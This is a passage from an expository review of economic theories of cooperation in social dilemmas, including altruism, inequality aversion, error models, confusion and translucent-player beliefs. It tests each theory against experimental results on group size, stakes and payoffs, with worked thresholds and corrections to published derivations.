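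Reducing the Traveler's Dilemma to two claims can change what kind of game it is. With claims of only 180 or 300 and a bonus of 5, someone who expects the other player to claim 300 does best to claim 300 too, so both claiming 300 becomes an equilibrium. With a bonus of 180, claiming 180 earns more whatever the other player does, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. This happens whenever the bonus exceeds the difference between the two claims. *Beliefs about others' intentions determine whether cooperation is the faster choice* describes an experiment with two prices and a reward large enough to meet this condition. Its participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, so their choices are weak evidence of how people behave with 121 possible claims and a small bonus.

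The strict definitions also fit the data badly. In the session with pairs shown round by round above, the twelve sellers chose 100 in six of their 120 choices and never chose 2, so 95% of the choices counted as neither cooperation nor defection. Nobody chose either number in the final round. In the final round of the session with groups of four, two of the twelve sellers charged 100 and four charged 2. Counting full cooperators would therefore give 17% cooperation in the groups of four, where the average winning price was 2.4, and zero in the pairs, where it was 37.8.

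Dufwenberg and Gneezy speculate that the two sellers who charged 100 in the last round were gambling, since they were earning almost nothing and would have earned only half a point by matching three rivals at 2. They were probably not being generous. Average winning prices, or joint earnings as a share of the maximum, describe such markets better than a cooperation rate does. If a theory predicts only a cooperation rate, we have to convert that prediction into one of these measures before comparing it with the experiments.

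## Can concern for others, or error, explain the patterns?

Concern for others can explain most of the patterns and error can explain some of them, but the simple versions of both theories fail on group size. If people care about the total that others receive, they should give more in larger groups when the return to each member stays the same, and they often do. But they should not cooperate less when a fixed benefit is shared among more people, and they seem to do that too. A dislike of inequality can explain the second result but not the first. Selfish people who make mistakes should ignore group size in both designs. A theory that combines two kinds of concern can explain both results, though it has more parameters to adjust.

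### Valuing what other people earn

Suppose a person values each cent that others receive as much as *a* cents of her own. Anna, in the stakes example, has *a* = 0.5. In the simple Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs her c and gives the other player b, so she cooperates if

*a* × b ≥ c, or *a* ≥ c/b.

This inequality is a threshold condition. It gives how large a personal trait must be, at given payoffs, for the person to cooperate. The other player's choice does not appear in it, because the person's gift delivers b whatever the other player does.

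Each person either meets the threshold or doesn't, so the cooperation rate can change gradually only if people differ in *a*. If values of *a* were spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of all players would cooperate at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, where the threshold is 0.5, and 90% would at a ratio of 10, where it is 0.1. Transfers in Capraro and colleagues' experiment rose less steeply, from roughly 58% to 80%, so to fit them, more people would need to have values near 0 and more would need values above 0.5. The theory therefore predicts that cooperation rises with the benefit-to-cost ratio, but it can predict the rate only after someone has measured how *a* varies.

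The same reasoning works when T, R, P and S vary separately. Against a cooperator, defecting earns a player T − R and costs the other R − S, so she cooperates if *a* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Against a defector, cooperating costs her P − S and gives the other T − P, so the threshold is (P − S)/(T − P). In one pair of Gächter and colleagues' games, S fell from 90 to 20 while T, R and P stayed at 600, 500 and 200. This lowers the threshold against a cooperator from 0.24 to 0.21 and raises the threshold against a defector from 0.28 to 0.45. Altruists who expect cooperation therefore become slightly more willing to cooperate, and those who expect defection become much less willing, which may be why changes in RISK had so little overall effect. But altruism also predicts that raising T to 800, with S at 90, would deter many people who expect cooperation, since their threshold rises from 0.24 to 0.73.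 Workers who saw only one game showed no such response on average.

In the public goods game, the cost per unit is 1 − ρ and the others' benefit is ρ(N − 1), so a person contributes if

*a* × ρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ.

The table shows the smallest *a* that satisfies this.

| Group size | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

At the low return, enlarging the group leads many people who care moderately about others to contribute. At the high return, people need very little concern for others to contribute even in a group of four, so enlarging the group adds few contributors. This resembles the results of Isaac and colleagues, whose larger groups gave more at ρ = 0.30 but not at 0.75.

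Weimann and colleagues' very small returns are a harder test. Their twelve combinations of return and group size have thresholds from 0.83 down to 0.19. In the three with a threshold of about 0.83, people gave 10% to 12%. In the five between 0.40 and 0.62, they gave 13% to 20%, and in the four between 0.19 and 0.27, 23% to 31%. The threshold puts the twelve averages in nearly the right order, although the return varied sixfold and the group size fivefold. (The distance between ρ and 1/N, which Weimann and colleagues prefer, orders them about as well.)

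Other results don't fit. Wu and colleagues held ρ at 0.4 and raised the group size from 4 to 40. The threshold fell from 0.50 to 0.04, but contributions stayed at just under 70%. Contributions also usually fall over the rounds, although the threshold stays the same. And most participants are conditional cooperators, who give less when they expect others to give less, but an altruist of this kind has no reason to do so.

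Concern for others fails more clearly to explain results from the shared-benefit design. The others together receive b at any group size, so the condition for cooperating is still *a* × b ≥ c, and pairs and groups of eleven should cooperate equally often. But in Barcelo and Capraro's experiment, the larger groups cooperated less.

### Disliking unequal earnings

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike earning more or less than others. A person's satisfaction is

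own earnings − envy × (average amount by which others are ahead) − guilt × (average amount by which others are behind).

Each average covers all the other members of the group. Members who are not ahead count as zero in the first average, and members who are not behind count as zero in the second. "Envy" and "guilt" are numbers that differ between people, with guilt between 0 and 1 and envy at least as large as guilt. In a pair, someone who is ahead and has a guilt of 0.5 is equally happy to keep a dollar or give it to the other player.

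Take a group of four with 10 cents each and ρ = 0.5. If everyone gives everything, each earns 20 cents. If one member gives nothing, she earns 25 cents and the others earn 15. She has gained 5 cents and is now 10 cents ahead of everyone else, so she prefers to contribute only if guilt × 10 ≥ 5. In general, someone who withholds x cents gains (1 − ρ)x and moves x ahead of the rest, because the pool pays everyone the same amount and drops out of the comparison. She contributes if

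guilt ≥ 1 − ρ.

Group size does not appear in the condition because the model averages over the other members. Fehr and Schmidt reach the same condition by proving that giving nothing is the best choice for anyone whose guilt is below 1 − ρ, whatever the others do.

Capraro and Halpern give a different threshold, (1 − ρ)/ρ, because they take the lead over the other members to be ρx instead of x, apparently by mistake. In the example, this would make the lead 5 cents instead of 10 and the threshold 1, which no one can reach. At ρ = 0.3 the threshold would be 2.3 instead of the correct 0.7, so nobody would want to contribute. The error does not affect their point about group size, because neither expression contains N.

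A person who is unsure about the others has to weigh guilt against envy. If she expects a share p of them to contribute everything and the rest nothing, she contributes when

guilt × p − envy × (1 − p) ≥ 1 − ρ.

A player with a guilt parameter of 0.6 and an envy parameter of 1 contributes if she expects at least 94% of the others to contribute when the return is ρ = 0.5, but only 78% when ρ = 0.75. So this theory, unlike altruism, produces conditional cooperators. It also predicts that people with the same expectations will give more when the return is higher, but Gächter and Marino Fages found only weak evidence of this.

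Selfish members can stop everyone else from cooperating. Let k be the number of members whose guilt is below 1 − ρ, which makes them unwilling to contribute. Fehr and Schmidt show that if k/(N − 1) is greater than ρ/2, nobody contributes in equilibrium, because the willing members would earn too much less than the unwilling ones. At ρ = 0.5, one unwilling member is enough to prevent cooperation in a group of four, while a group of 41 may still cooperate with up to ten.

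To work out how often groups should succeed, Fehr and Schmidt estimated how common guilt is from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They put 40% of people at a guilt of 0.6 and everybody else below 0.5. If ρ is 0.5, everyone is then willing to contribute in 16% of pairs and in under 3% of groups of four. A group of eight can succeed with one unwilling member, but fewer than 1% of groups that size have no more than one. This calculation assumes that people know each other's types, which they don't at the start of a game. It may explain why larger groups at Nottingham cooperated less after some experience when the return was high, but it can't explain why they gave more when the return was low.

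Two results support the model. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73% of participants gave nothing in the final round, close to the near-total free riding they had predicted using figures from a different game. Those figures also implied that 61% of groups of four could sustain full contributions when players could pay to punish each other. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter that allowed such punishment, about 80% of participants contributed fully in the last round. The model did fairly well given the source of its figures, though Fehr and Schmidt call their comparison rough.

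The theory also predicts less cooperation when a fixed benefit goes to more people. With b = 30 cents and c = 10 cents, a lone defector in a pair ends up 40 cents ahead of her partner, because she saves 10 cents and deprives him of 30. In a group of eleven, she deprives each of the others of only 3 cents and ends up 13 cents ahead of them. In general, she cooperates if

guilt ≥ c/(c + b/(N − 1)),

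which rises from 0.25 in pairs to 0.77 in groups of eleven.

### Caring about the total and about the worst-off

People may not dislike inequality as much as this theory requires. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin ran 29 small games with 467 participants and found that about half would give up a little money to raise total earnings, even if this increased inequality. Few would pay to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's earnings.

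One of Charness and Rabin's games isolates envy particularly well. A player who would receive 400 units either way decided whether the other player got 750 or 400. Anyone with any envy should choose 400. Only 6% did when the other player had just passed up an outcome that would have left the chooser with nothing, compared with 30% when the other player had made no move or a nasty one. Some people therefore seem to mind being behind, but most don't mind enough to act on it, even when doing so wouldn't lower their own payoff. Only 36 people took part in the session with the 6% result, and Charness and Rabin do not claim to have disproved inequality aversion.

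Their alternative has two parts. People care about the total that everyone earns, and they care especially about whoever earns least. Leaving out reciprocity, a person's satisfaction is

(1 − w) × own earnings + w × [d × lowest earnings in the group + (1 − d) × total earnings].

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about the group as opposed to herself, and d is how much of that concern goes to the worst-off member. If d = 0, her own earnings count fully and everyone else's count at w, so she is the altruist from before with *a* = w. This version has the same weakness, since the total benefit in the shared-benefit game does not depend on group size.

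With d above zero, the worst-off member makes the difference. If everyone else cooperates and one person defects, each cooperator loses b/(N − 1), and the cooperators become the worst-off. In a pair, the lowest earnings fall by 30 cents, but in a group of eleven they fall by only 3. A player who expects the others to cooperate therefore cooperates in the shared-benefit game if

w × [d × b/(N − 1) + (1 − d) × (b − c)] ≥ (1 − w) × c,

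and in the public goods game if

w × [d × ρ + (1 − d) × (ρN − 1)] ≥ (1 − w) × (1 − ρ).

A larger N makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier. The table applies the three theories to Barcelo and Capraro's games, with d set at 0.5 for illustration. More people should cooperate when the threshold is lower.

| Game | Group size | Altruism: smallest *a* | Inequality aversion: smallest guilt | Charness and Rabin: smallest w | Observed cooperation |
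|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game, ρ = 0.5 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 39% |
| Public goods game, ρ = 0.5 | 40 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 69% |
| Shared-benefit Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 41% |
| Shared-benefit Prisoner's Dilemma | 11 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 26% |

Only Charness and Rabin's full form predicts changes in the right direction in both games, and it does so for any d between 0 and 1. With d = 0.5, it also puts all four results in the right order.

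That success depends on what people expect others to do. If a player in a pair thinks her partner will defect, cooperating would leave her worst off, at minus 10 cents, so concern for the worst-off is a reason not to cooperate. In a group of eleven, someone else has almost certainly cooperated, so her cooperation still adds 3 cents to the lowest earnings. When players expect fewer than about a third of others to cooperate, the prediction therefore reverses, and larger groups should cooperate slightly more. Actual cooperation was between 26% and 41%, so it isn't obvious whether people expected more or less than a third of others to cooperate.

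Capraro and Halpern judge that Charness and Rabin's theory also predicts the patterns in the Traveler's Dilemma and price competition, and it does predict the right directions. With d = 0.5, a player who expects the other to claim the maximum needs a w of 0.50 to match that claim when the bonus is 5, and 0.66 when it is 180. If the maximum price is 100, a seller needs a w of 0.66 to charge it with one rival and 0.85 with three. But these thresholds are much higher than those in the table, because a tiny undercut takes money from others while barely reducing the total. Very few people should charge 100 out of concern for their rivals, so the high prices that pairs often reached need another explanation.

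The results of Schneider and Shields's unequal Prisoner's Dilemma are also hard for the theory to explain. Raising one player's payoff for mutual cooperation from $4 to $6 increased the total without reducing the worse-off player's payoff, but people did not cooperate more. Charness and Rabin's fuller model, in which people stop caring about anyone who seems selfish, could explain such results, as well as conditional cooperation. However, it adds several more parameters, and they don't recommend using it in its current form to fit data.

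### Choosing with error

Perhaps some cooperation is just a mistake that costs little. In a 1995 paper, McKelvey and Palfrey turned this idea into a theory called quantal response equilibrium. In its usual "logit" version, people choose every option some of the time, but they choose options with higher expected earnings more often. The probability of an option is proportional to

exp(expected earnings/μ),

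where μ measures how error-prone people are. If μ is close to zero, they nearly always pick the best option, and if it is very large, they choose at random. It is an equilibrium because each player's expected earnings take into account that the others make errors in the same way.

In the simple Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always earns c less than defecting. The odds of cooperating are therefore exp(−c/μ) to 1, whatever the other player does. If c and μ are both 10 cents, 27% of players cooperate. Neither the benefit b nor the number of people who share it affects these odds. Cooperation stays below 50% because defecting always earns more, and even a player who ignored the payoffs would cooperate only half the time. Capraro and Halpern reject the theory for social dilemmas because people exceeded this limit, transferring close to 80% of their money when the multiplier was 10.

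Higher stakes are another problem for the theory. If every payoff were ten times larger and μ stayed at 10 cents, it predicts that cooperation in the example would fall from 27% to about one person in 22,000. Kocher and colleagues raised the stakes fivefold in a public goods game, and cooperation did not collapse. Supporters of the theory can reply that people tolerate bigger errors when sums are bigger, but then μ is not a fixed trait.

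Error explains behavior much better in the Traveler's Dilemma, where one player's mistakes change the other's best choice. If claims run from 80 to 200 cents and the other player picks a number at random, raising your own claim by a cent earns you one more cent whenever the other claim is higher still, but it may turn your bonus into a penalty. With a bonus of k cents, the most profitable claim against this random opponent is about 200 − 2k, or the minimum of 80 if that is higher. For the six bonuses that Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt used, this gives claims of 190, 180, 160, 150, 100 and 80. Their students' claims averaged 195, 186, 119, 138, 85 and 81.

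Real opponents do not choose at random, and in a logit equilibrium each player responds to the other's imperfect responses. A larger bonus still lowers claims, and the logit equilibrium that Capra and colleagues fitted to their data reproduced the fall they observed. A similar calculation works for price competition. With N sellers, the most profitable price against rivals who choose prices up to 100 at random is about 100/N, which is 50 for two sellers, 33 for three and 25 for four.

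Error has a large effect in these games because a selfish player who expects others to make mistakes has good reason to make a high claim herself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, her best reply is to defect even if she expects mistakes.

### Altruism and error together

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, modelled people who make errors and also care about others. With error alone, contributions rise with ρ because giving costs less, as Goeree and colleagues also argue for one-shot games, but average contributions stay below half the endowment and N has no effect.

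Altruism brings N into the model. A contribution now has a net cost of 1 − ρ − *a*ρ(N − 1), and the altruist's threshold condition is the point where this cost reaches zero. Without error, everyone would give nothing below that point and everything above it. With error, the change is gradual. People usually give less than half in smaller groups and more than half once N exceeds

1 + (1 − ρ)/(*a*ρ).

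Anderson and colleagues estimated *a* and μ from experiments by Isaac and Walker and by Isaac and colleagues, assuming that both are the same for everyone. They used only the last five of ten rounds, when behaviour had settled down. The estimates were *a* = 0.067 and μ = 2.6 cents, so a person would value a dollar for someone else at about 7 cents of her own. With these values, the model predicts that groups of more than 36 give more than half at ρ = 0.3, and that groups of more than 6 do so at ρ = 0.75. The table shows the model's averages at ρ = 0.3.

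| Group size | Endowment | Contributions from the model | Observed contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62 cents | 7% | 6% |
| 10 | 25 cents | 19% | 23% |
| 40 | 50 cents | 63% | 58% |

With two parameters, the model fits these averages closely. It does worse at ρ = 0.75, where it predicts a rise from 42% in groups of four to 56% in groups of ten, while the data show no effect of group size. When Anderson and colleagues used only the data from the higher return, they found no sign of altruism.

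They also tested for warm glow, Ben's motive for giving, and found no evidence of it. Palfrey and Prisbrey had found the opposite in four-player games, with warm glow and no altruism. Anderson and colleagues point out that the two estimates lead to nearly the same choices in those games. Unless the group size changes, a fixed bonus for giving is hard to tell apart from concern for the three other players.

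The estimates don't carry over to one-shot games. In Barcelo and Capraro's two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, someone with *a* = 0.067 values the partner's 30 cents at 2 cents, less than the 10 cents that cooperating costs. With μ at 2.6 cents, only 4% would cooperate, but 41% did. No single pair of values for *a* and μ describes both one-shot and repeated games, perhaps because people in the later rounds of a repeated game have become less generous after seeing others free-ride, or less confused after seeing their own earnings.

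The combined theory does have an advantage over fixed thresholds. Around 30% of Gächter and colleagues' students cooperated in a game with a high temptation payoff and defected in an otherwise identical game with a low one. An altruist who makes no errors would never do that if she expected the other player to cooperate. She might if she expected defection, because a higher temptation payoff makes her cooperation worth more to the other player. Someone who sometimes errs would occasionally do it, whatever she expected.

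### Is much of the giving confusion?

In the logit model, players make an error less often the more money it costs them. But a player who misunderstands the rules may make the same costly choice every time. For example, a player who mistakenly believes that she earns most by matching what the others give would act exactly like a conditional cooperator.

Andreoni's *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995) was an early attempt to separate kindness from confusion. He paid some participants according to how their earnings ranked against the others'. Giving then lowers a player's rank and can't make the group better off, so he attributed any remaining contributions to confusion. About half of all cooperation in the ordinary game seemed to come from people who understood the incentives and gave anyway. Anderson and colleagues object that paying by rank changes the game, so contributions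 under that rule may not measure the errors people make in the ordinary game.

Having participants play with computers is a more direct method. A computer can't benefit from a contribution, so altruism and guilt give no reason to contribute. Houser and Kurzban (2002) used this method in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* and also attributed about half of contributions to confusion. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found that participants gave more to a group of computers when the computers gave more, much as conditional cooperators do with people, and concluded that conditional cooperation is largely a sign of misunderstanding.

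In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried to refute the idea that error explains cooperation. Participants had to answer ten control questions correctly before playing. Afterwards, 2.5% in one study and 4% in the other failed a question about which contribution would earn them the most in a one-shot game. On this measure, almost everyone understood the incentives.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied within months, in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, that 74% of the participants in Wang and colleagues' second study failed a different question, which Burton-Chellew and colleagues had used. It asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a single round depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no. A person could get the first question right and the second wrong if she thinks that her choice can influence the others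 within the same round. Contributions to computers also rose over the rounds, which is hard to explain as kindness.

Wang and colleagues found no link between wrong answers to this question and behavioural type, but Strømland and colleagues reply that 72 participants are too few to detect one. They point to an earlier experiment by Fosgaard and colleagues with 2,042 people, in which about 40% failed a question like the one Wang and colleagues wrote, even after passing a quiz. In that experiment, the mix of types differed substantially between people who understood and people who didn't. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer control questions. Wang and colleagues' study therefore can't show that better instructions reduced confusion.

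The critics are right that the quiz did not remove confusion. But a wrong answer to an abstract question does not show that confusion caused the giving. Some people may have answered with later rounds in mind, where what others do in the current round could matter. Contributions to computers are better evidence that confusion caused giving, though some people may carry over a habit that serves them well with humans.

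Confusion may also explain why contributions fall over time. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) argue that self-interested learning contributes more to this decline than fairness does. Experimenters usually show players both their own earnings and what others gave, but this study of 616 people in Switzerland separated the two. Contributions fell mainly when players could see their own earnings, and much less when they could see only what others had given. This suggests that people gave less more because they learned that giving doesn't pay than because they were retaliating against free riders. Over half of the participants described their own motives as selfish.

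Learning can't fully explain the decline in contributions, though. Andreoni, and later Croson, told participants after the last round that there was time to play again, and contributions jumped back up. People who had only learned how to earn more would have had no reason to start giving again.

The amount of confusion matters less for explaining these patterns than whether it changes with payoffs. Random confusion makes every payoff effect look smaller, but systematic confusion could create one if, for example, people who misread the game were drawn to larger numbers. Goeree and colleagues found that people gave more when only the other members' return rose. This fits concern for others, but confused players might also have responded to the larger number.

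In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, Struwe and colleagues found no effect of ρ in an online experiment and considered whether confusion could explain this. Contributions were far from random, and only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task. Excluding them made no difference. However, people who misunderstand a game often don't know it, so these reports are weak evidence. If the null result holds up, it is a problem for all the theories in this section, since altruism, inequality aversion and the logit model each predict more giving at a higher return.

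Confusion is probably a smaller problem in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only two choices and four payoffs. Cooperation still rose with the gain from mutual cooperation when Gächter and colleagues quizzed people on the payoffs before every game. Having people play against a computer at several values of b would directly test whether concern for the other player explains this rise. If cooperation rose with b as much as it does against a person, that concern could not be the reason.

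## Can the belief that others will notice one's defection explain the patterns?

The belief that others will notice a defection predicts most of the six patterns, even for people who care only about their own earnings. But this theory explains the effects of group size no better than simple altruism does, and it can't explain why people cooperate after the other players have chosen. It also requires participants to think that a stranger at another computer is quite likely to detect a change of mind.

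### A decision that might leak

Game theorists usually assume that players are opaque, meaning that if one player changes her mind, the others still act as planned. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops this assumption. In its example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r and being sued brings a large penalty p, so suing pays more whatever the other firm does. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak.

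Suppose a firm expects the other not to sue, but thinks that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would then sue as well. Suing brings a reward r and an expected penalty of εp, so the firm doesn't sue if εp is greater than r. With a reward of $1 million and a penalty of $20 million, the firm doesn't sue if it thinks the chance of a leak is above 5%. This holds even if the plan would never leak, because the firm's choice depends only on what it believes would happen if it sued.

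If players can hold any belief about how others would react, theory rules out very little. Halpern and Pass show that an option is then irrational only if the most it could earn is less than the least that some other option could earn. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating could earn as much as R and defecting as little as P, so cooperation can be rational whether R is a penny more than P or a hundred times as much. To predict how cooperation changes with the payoffs, we need more specific assumptions about beliefs.

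### Two beliefs and a threshold

Capraro and Halpern use two probabilities to model the belief that others will notice one's defection. A player who intends to cooperate thinks that each of the others will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she switched to defecting, each of them would notice with probability α and would then defect too. In her view, defecting therefore lowers the chance that any given player cooperates from β to (1 − α)β.

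In the simple Prisoner's Dilemma, she expects to earn βb − c by cooperating and (1 − α)βb by defecting. She cooperates if

βb − c ≥ (1 − α)βb, which simplifies to αβb ≥ c.

With b = 30 cents and c = 10 cents, an entirely selfish player whose α and β are both 0.6 expects 0.6 × 30 − 10 = 8 cents from cooperating and 0.4 × 0.6 × 30 = 7.2 cents from defecting, so she cooperates. If she thought that nobody could notice her defection, she would expect 18 cents from defecting and would defect.

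In the public goods game, with an endowment of 1, she expects β(N − 1) of the others to contribute. If she contributes everything, she earns ρ(1 + β(N − 1)) on average. If she keeps everything, she earns 1 + ρ(1 − α)β(N − 1). Contributing is at least as good if

αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ.

In a group of four with 10 cents each and ρ = 0.5, Clara expects 14 cents from contributing and 13.6 cents from keeping her money.

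These are the altruist's two conditions from the previous section, with αβ in place of *a*. Clara cares about nobody else, yet in these games she behaves like someone who values each cent that others receive at 0.36 cents of her own. The theory therefore explains the same patterns as altruism. Because β is part of the condition, it also predicts, which altruism does not, that people who expect more cooperation from others are more willing to cooperate themselves. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the conditions, so the theory predicts that stakes have no effect, which is roughly what one-stake experiments found for modest sums.

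The difficulty is that α has to be large. When Capraro, Jordan and Rand doubled each transfer, cooperating made sense only for someone with an αβ of at least 0.5. A person who was 80% sure that her partner would cooperate would have to think he had at least a 63% chance of noticing her defection. If α and β were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, 15% of people would cooperate at a multiplier of 2 and 67% at a multiplier of 10. Actual transfers at those multipliers averaged roughly 58% and 80%. To match those figures, more than half of the participants would need to be confident both that their partner would cooperate and that he would notice if they defected.

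A different problem appears when T, R, P and S vary separately. A defector always earns at least P, even if the other player notices, so a belief about detection can justify cooperating only if cooperating earns at least P on average. In one of Gächter and colleagues' games, R was 500 tokens, P was 400 and S was 40, so cooperating earns 400 on average only if β is at least 78%. Yet half of the online workers who played only that game cooperated. Those workers may have been that optimistic, but people who cooperated in half of the eight games put the chance that the other player would cooperate at only 61%, on average, in the games where they cooperated.

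### The Traveler's Dilemma

The same two beliefs apply to the Traveler's Dilemma if the other player claims either the maximum H or the minimum L. With a bonus of k, a player who claims H expects

βH + (1 − β)(L − k).

She has two tempting alternatives. If she claims L, she expects L + (1 − α)βk, and claiming H is at least as good if

k ≤ β(H − L)/(1 − αβ).

If she undercuts by one and claims H − 1, she expects

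(1 − α)β(H − 1 + k) + (1 − β + αβ)(L − k).

Claiming H is at least as good as this if k(1 − 2α) ≤ 1 + α(H − L − 1). This always holds when α is at least a half. When α is smaller, it becomes

k ≤ (1 + α(H − L − 1))/(1 − 2α).

Capraro and Halpern give a different bound, (H − L − 1)/(1 − 2α), which must be an algebra mistake. If nobody can notice a defection (α = 0) and claims run from 180 to 300, their bound implies that a player who is confident that her opponent will claim 300 should also claim 300 at any bonus up to 119. But with a bonus of 5, claiming 299 against 300 earns 304, so claiming 300 can't be best. The corrected bound correctly implies that a player who doesn't expect detection resists undercutting only if the bonus is at most 1.

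The corrected conditions for claims from 180 to 300 are as follows.

| Bonus | Smallest α | Smallest β at that α | Smallest β if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| 180 | 37% | 96% | 60% |

At the small bonus, almost anyone with a slight worry about detection should claim 300. At the large one, a player has to be nearly certain that her opponent will cooperate or that she will be found out to claim 300. This agrees with the split Goeree and Holt found in their one-shot experiment. The correction doesn't change the predicted direction, but it means that some belief in detection is necessary even at the small bonus, where the printed bound requires none.

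The theory does less well between these extremes. It predicts that Clara would also claim the maximum in Capra and colleagues' game at bonuses of 50 and 80, where students ended up claiming close to the minimum. Perhaps β had fallen by then because they had seen low claims. But if so, their claims fell mostly because of experience, and the theory doesn't model how people learn.

### Price competition

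With N sellers, charging the highest price H wins a share H/N if everyone else charges H too, so it earns β^(N−1) × H/N on average. Undercutting by one earns [(1 − α)β]^(N−1) × (H − 1). In the version of their paper that contains the proofs, Capraro and Halpern dismiss this alternative, writing that charging H is "clearly" at least as good. It is so only if

(1 − α)^(N−1) ≤ H/(N(H − 1)).

With two sellers and a top price of 100, α must be at least 0.495 for a seller to charge 100. A seller with a β of 0.6 and an α of 0.3 earns 30 points on average by charging 100 and nearly 42 by charging 99. She therefore undercuts, although the result as printed predicts that she will charge 100.

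Capraro and Halpern added the missing condition in the 2016 conference version but repeated the bound for the Traveler's Dilemma. The abstract of the 2019 journal version, in *Rationality and Society*, still presents the theory as recovering many of the regularities in all four games.

The missing condition affects what the theory predicts about the number of sellers. The other alternative, charging the floor L, earns L(1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1))/N, where γ = (1 − α)β. (Capraro and Halpern leave this as a longer sum and say that a simple formula seems difficult to find.) Putting both conditions together for a floor of 2 and a top price of 100 gives this:

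| Sellers | Smallest α, to resist charging 99 | Smallest β, to resist charging 2, if α = 0.5 | Share charging 100 if α and β are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 45% |

With more sellers, it is harder to be confident that everyone will charge 100, but somebody is more likely to notice an undercut. These two effects nearly cancel out between two and four sellers. The predicted decline becomes large only in bigger groups, reaching about 25% with ten sellers. The theory therefore does not clearly predict the gap that Dufwenberg and Gneezy found between pairs and larger groups, unless beliefs are distributed in some particular way. Real sellers also did not often charge exactly 100, even in pairs.

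The theory still predicts that a higher price floor reduces cooperation, since it makes giving up on cooperation more attractive. But it also predicts a larger effect with more sellers. If α is 0.5, raising the floor from 2 to 10 raises the necessary β from 0.02 to 0.11 with two sellers, and from 0.29 to 0.51 with four. Dufwenberg and colleagues found an effect with two sellers but not with four. This is only mild evidence against the theory, because prices with four sellers had little room to fall.

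### Group size

If α and β stay the same, the theory predicts no effect of group size when a fixed benefit is shared. Each of the N − 1 other players provides b/(N − 1) with probability β, so Clara expects to receive βb at any group size. If she defects, she expects to lose a fraction α of it, so the condition for cooperation is still αβb ≥ c. Barcelo and Capraro found weak evidence of less cooperation in their larger group.

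When each person's return stays the same, the theory predicts more cooperation in larger groups, as altruism does, but here the reason is that more people might notice a defection and stop giving. At a return of 0.75, cooperation requires αβ to be at least 0.33 in a pair but only 0.05 in a group of eight, so larger groups should give considerably more at the start. In Nosenzo and colleagues' experiment, larger groups gave the same as smaller ones at the start and less later.

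The theory could accommodate these results if α fell as groups grew, plausibly because people feel less visible in a crowd. If α fell in inverse proportion to the number of other players, group size would have no effect in the fixed-return design, and cooperation would fall in the shared-benefit design. If α fell more slowly, cooperation would rise with group size in the first design and fall in the second, which is what Barcelo and Capraro reported. But without a measurement of α, anyone can choose a rate of decline that fits whatever the experimenters found.

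### When the other player has already chosen

A player's change of mind can affect another player's choice only if the other hasn't yet chosen. If a selfish player knows the other's choice, α is irrelevant and she should defect. Capraro and Halpern count this prediction in the theory's favour because it fits a well-known experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*. Participants defected 97% of the time when told beforehand that the other player had defected, 84% when told that he had cooperated, and 63% when they didn't know.

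A person who would defect whether the other player had cooperated or defected has no obvious reason to cooperate when she doesn't know which the other player chose. Under what economists call the sure-thing principle, if you would choose the same option however an event turned out, you should choose it before you find out. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people fail to think through each possibility separately, and that some engage in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if their choice could influence the other player's while knowing that it can't. Capraro and Halpern's theory instead explains the pattern with an ordinary belief about cause and effect. Clara cooperates when she doesn't know the other player's choice because she thinks that defecting might change it.

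Group percentages don't necessarily show that individuals break the principle. In *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025) point out that half of a group might defect only when they know the other player defected, and the other half only when they know the other player cooperated. All of them might then reasonably cooperate when they don't know the other player's choice. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive a stricter test. If 97% defect in one known case and 84% in the other, at least 81% must defect in both, and all of these should defect when they don't know. The table applies this test to the original experiment and to replications by Li and Taplin and by Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006). The defection rates are listed in the latter's paper, *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects*.

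| Experiment | Knew the other defected | Knew the other cooperated | Did not know | Lowest rate in the "did not know" column that fits the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% | 81% |
| Li and Taplin | 83% | 66% | 60% | 49% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 91% | 84% | 66% | 75% |

In the original experiment, people must have broken the principle in at least 18% of cases. Li and Taplin's results are consistent with people never breaking it. Busemeyer and colleagues also list a replication by Croson, with rates of 67%, 32% and 30%, but according to Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, Croson asked participants to guess the other's choice instead of telling them. Guessing doesn't rule out that the other will detect a defection, so that experiment doesn't test the theory.

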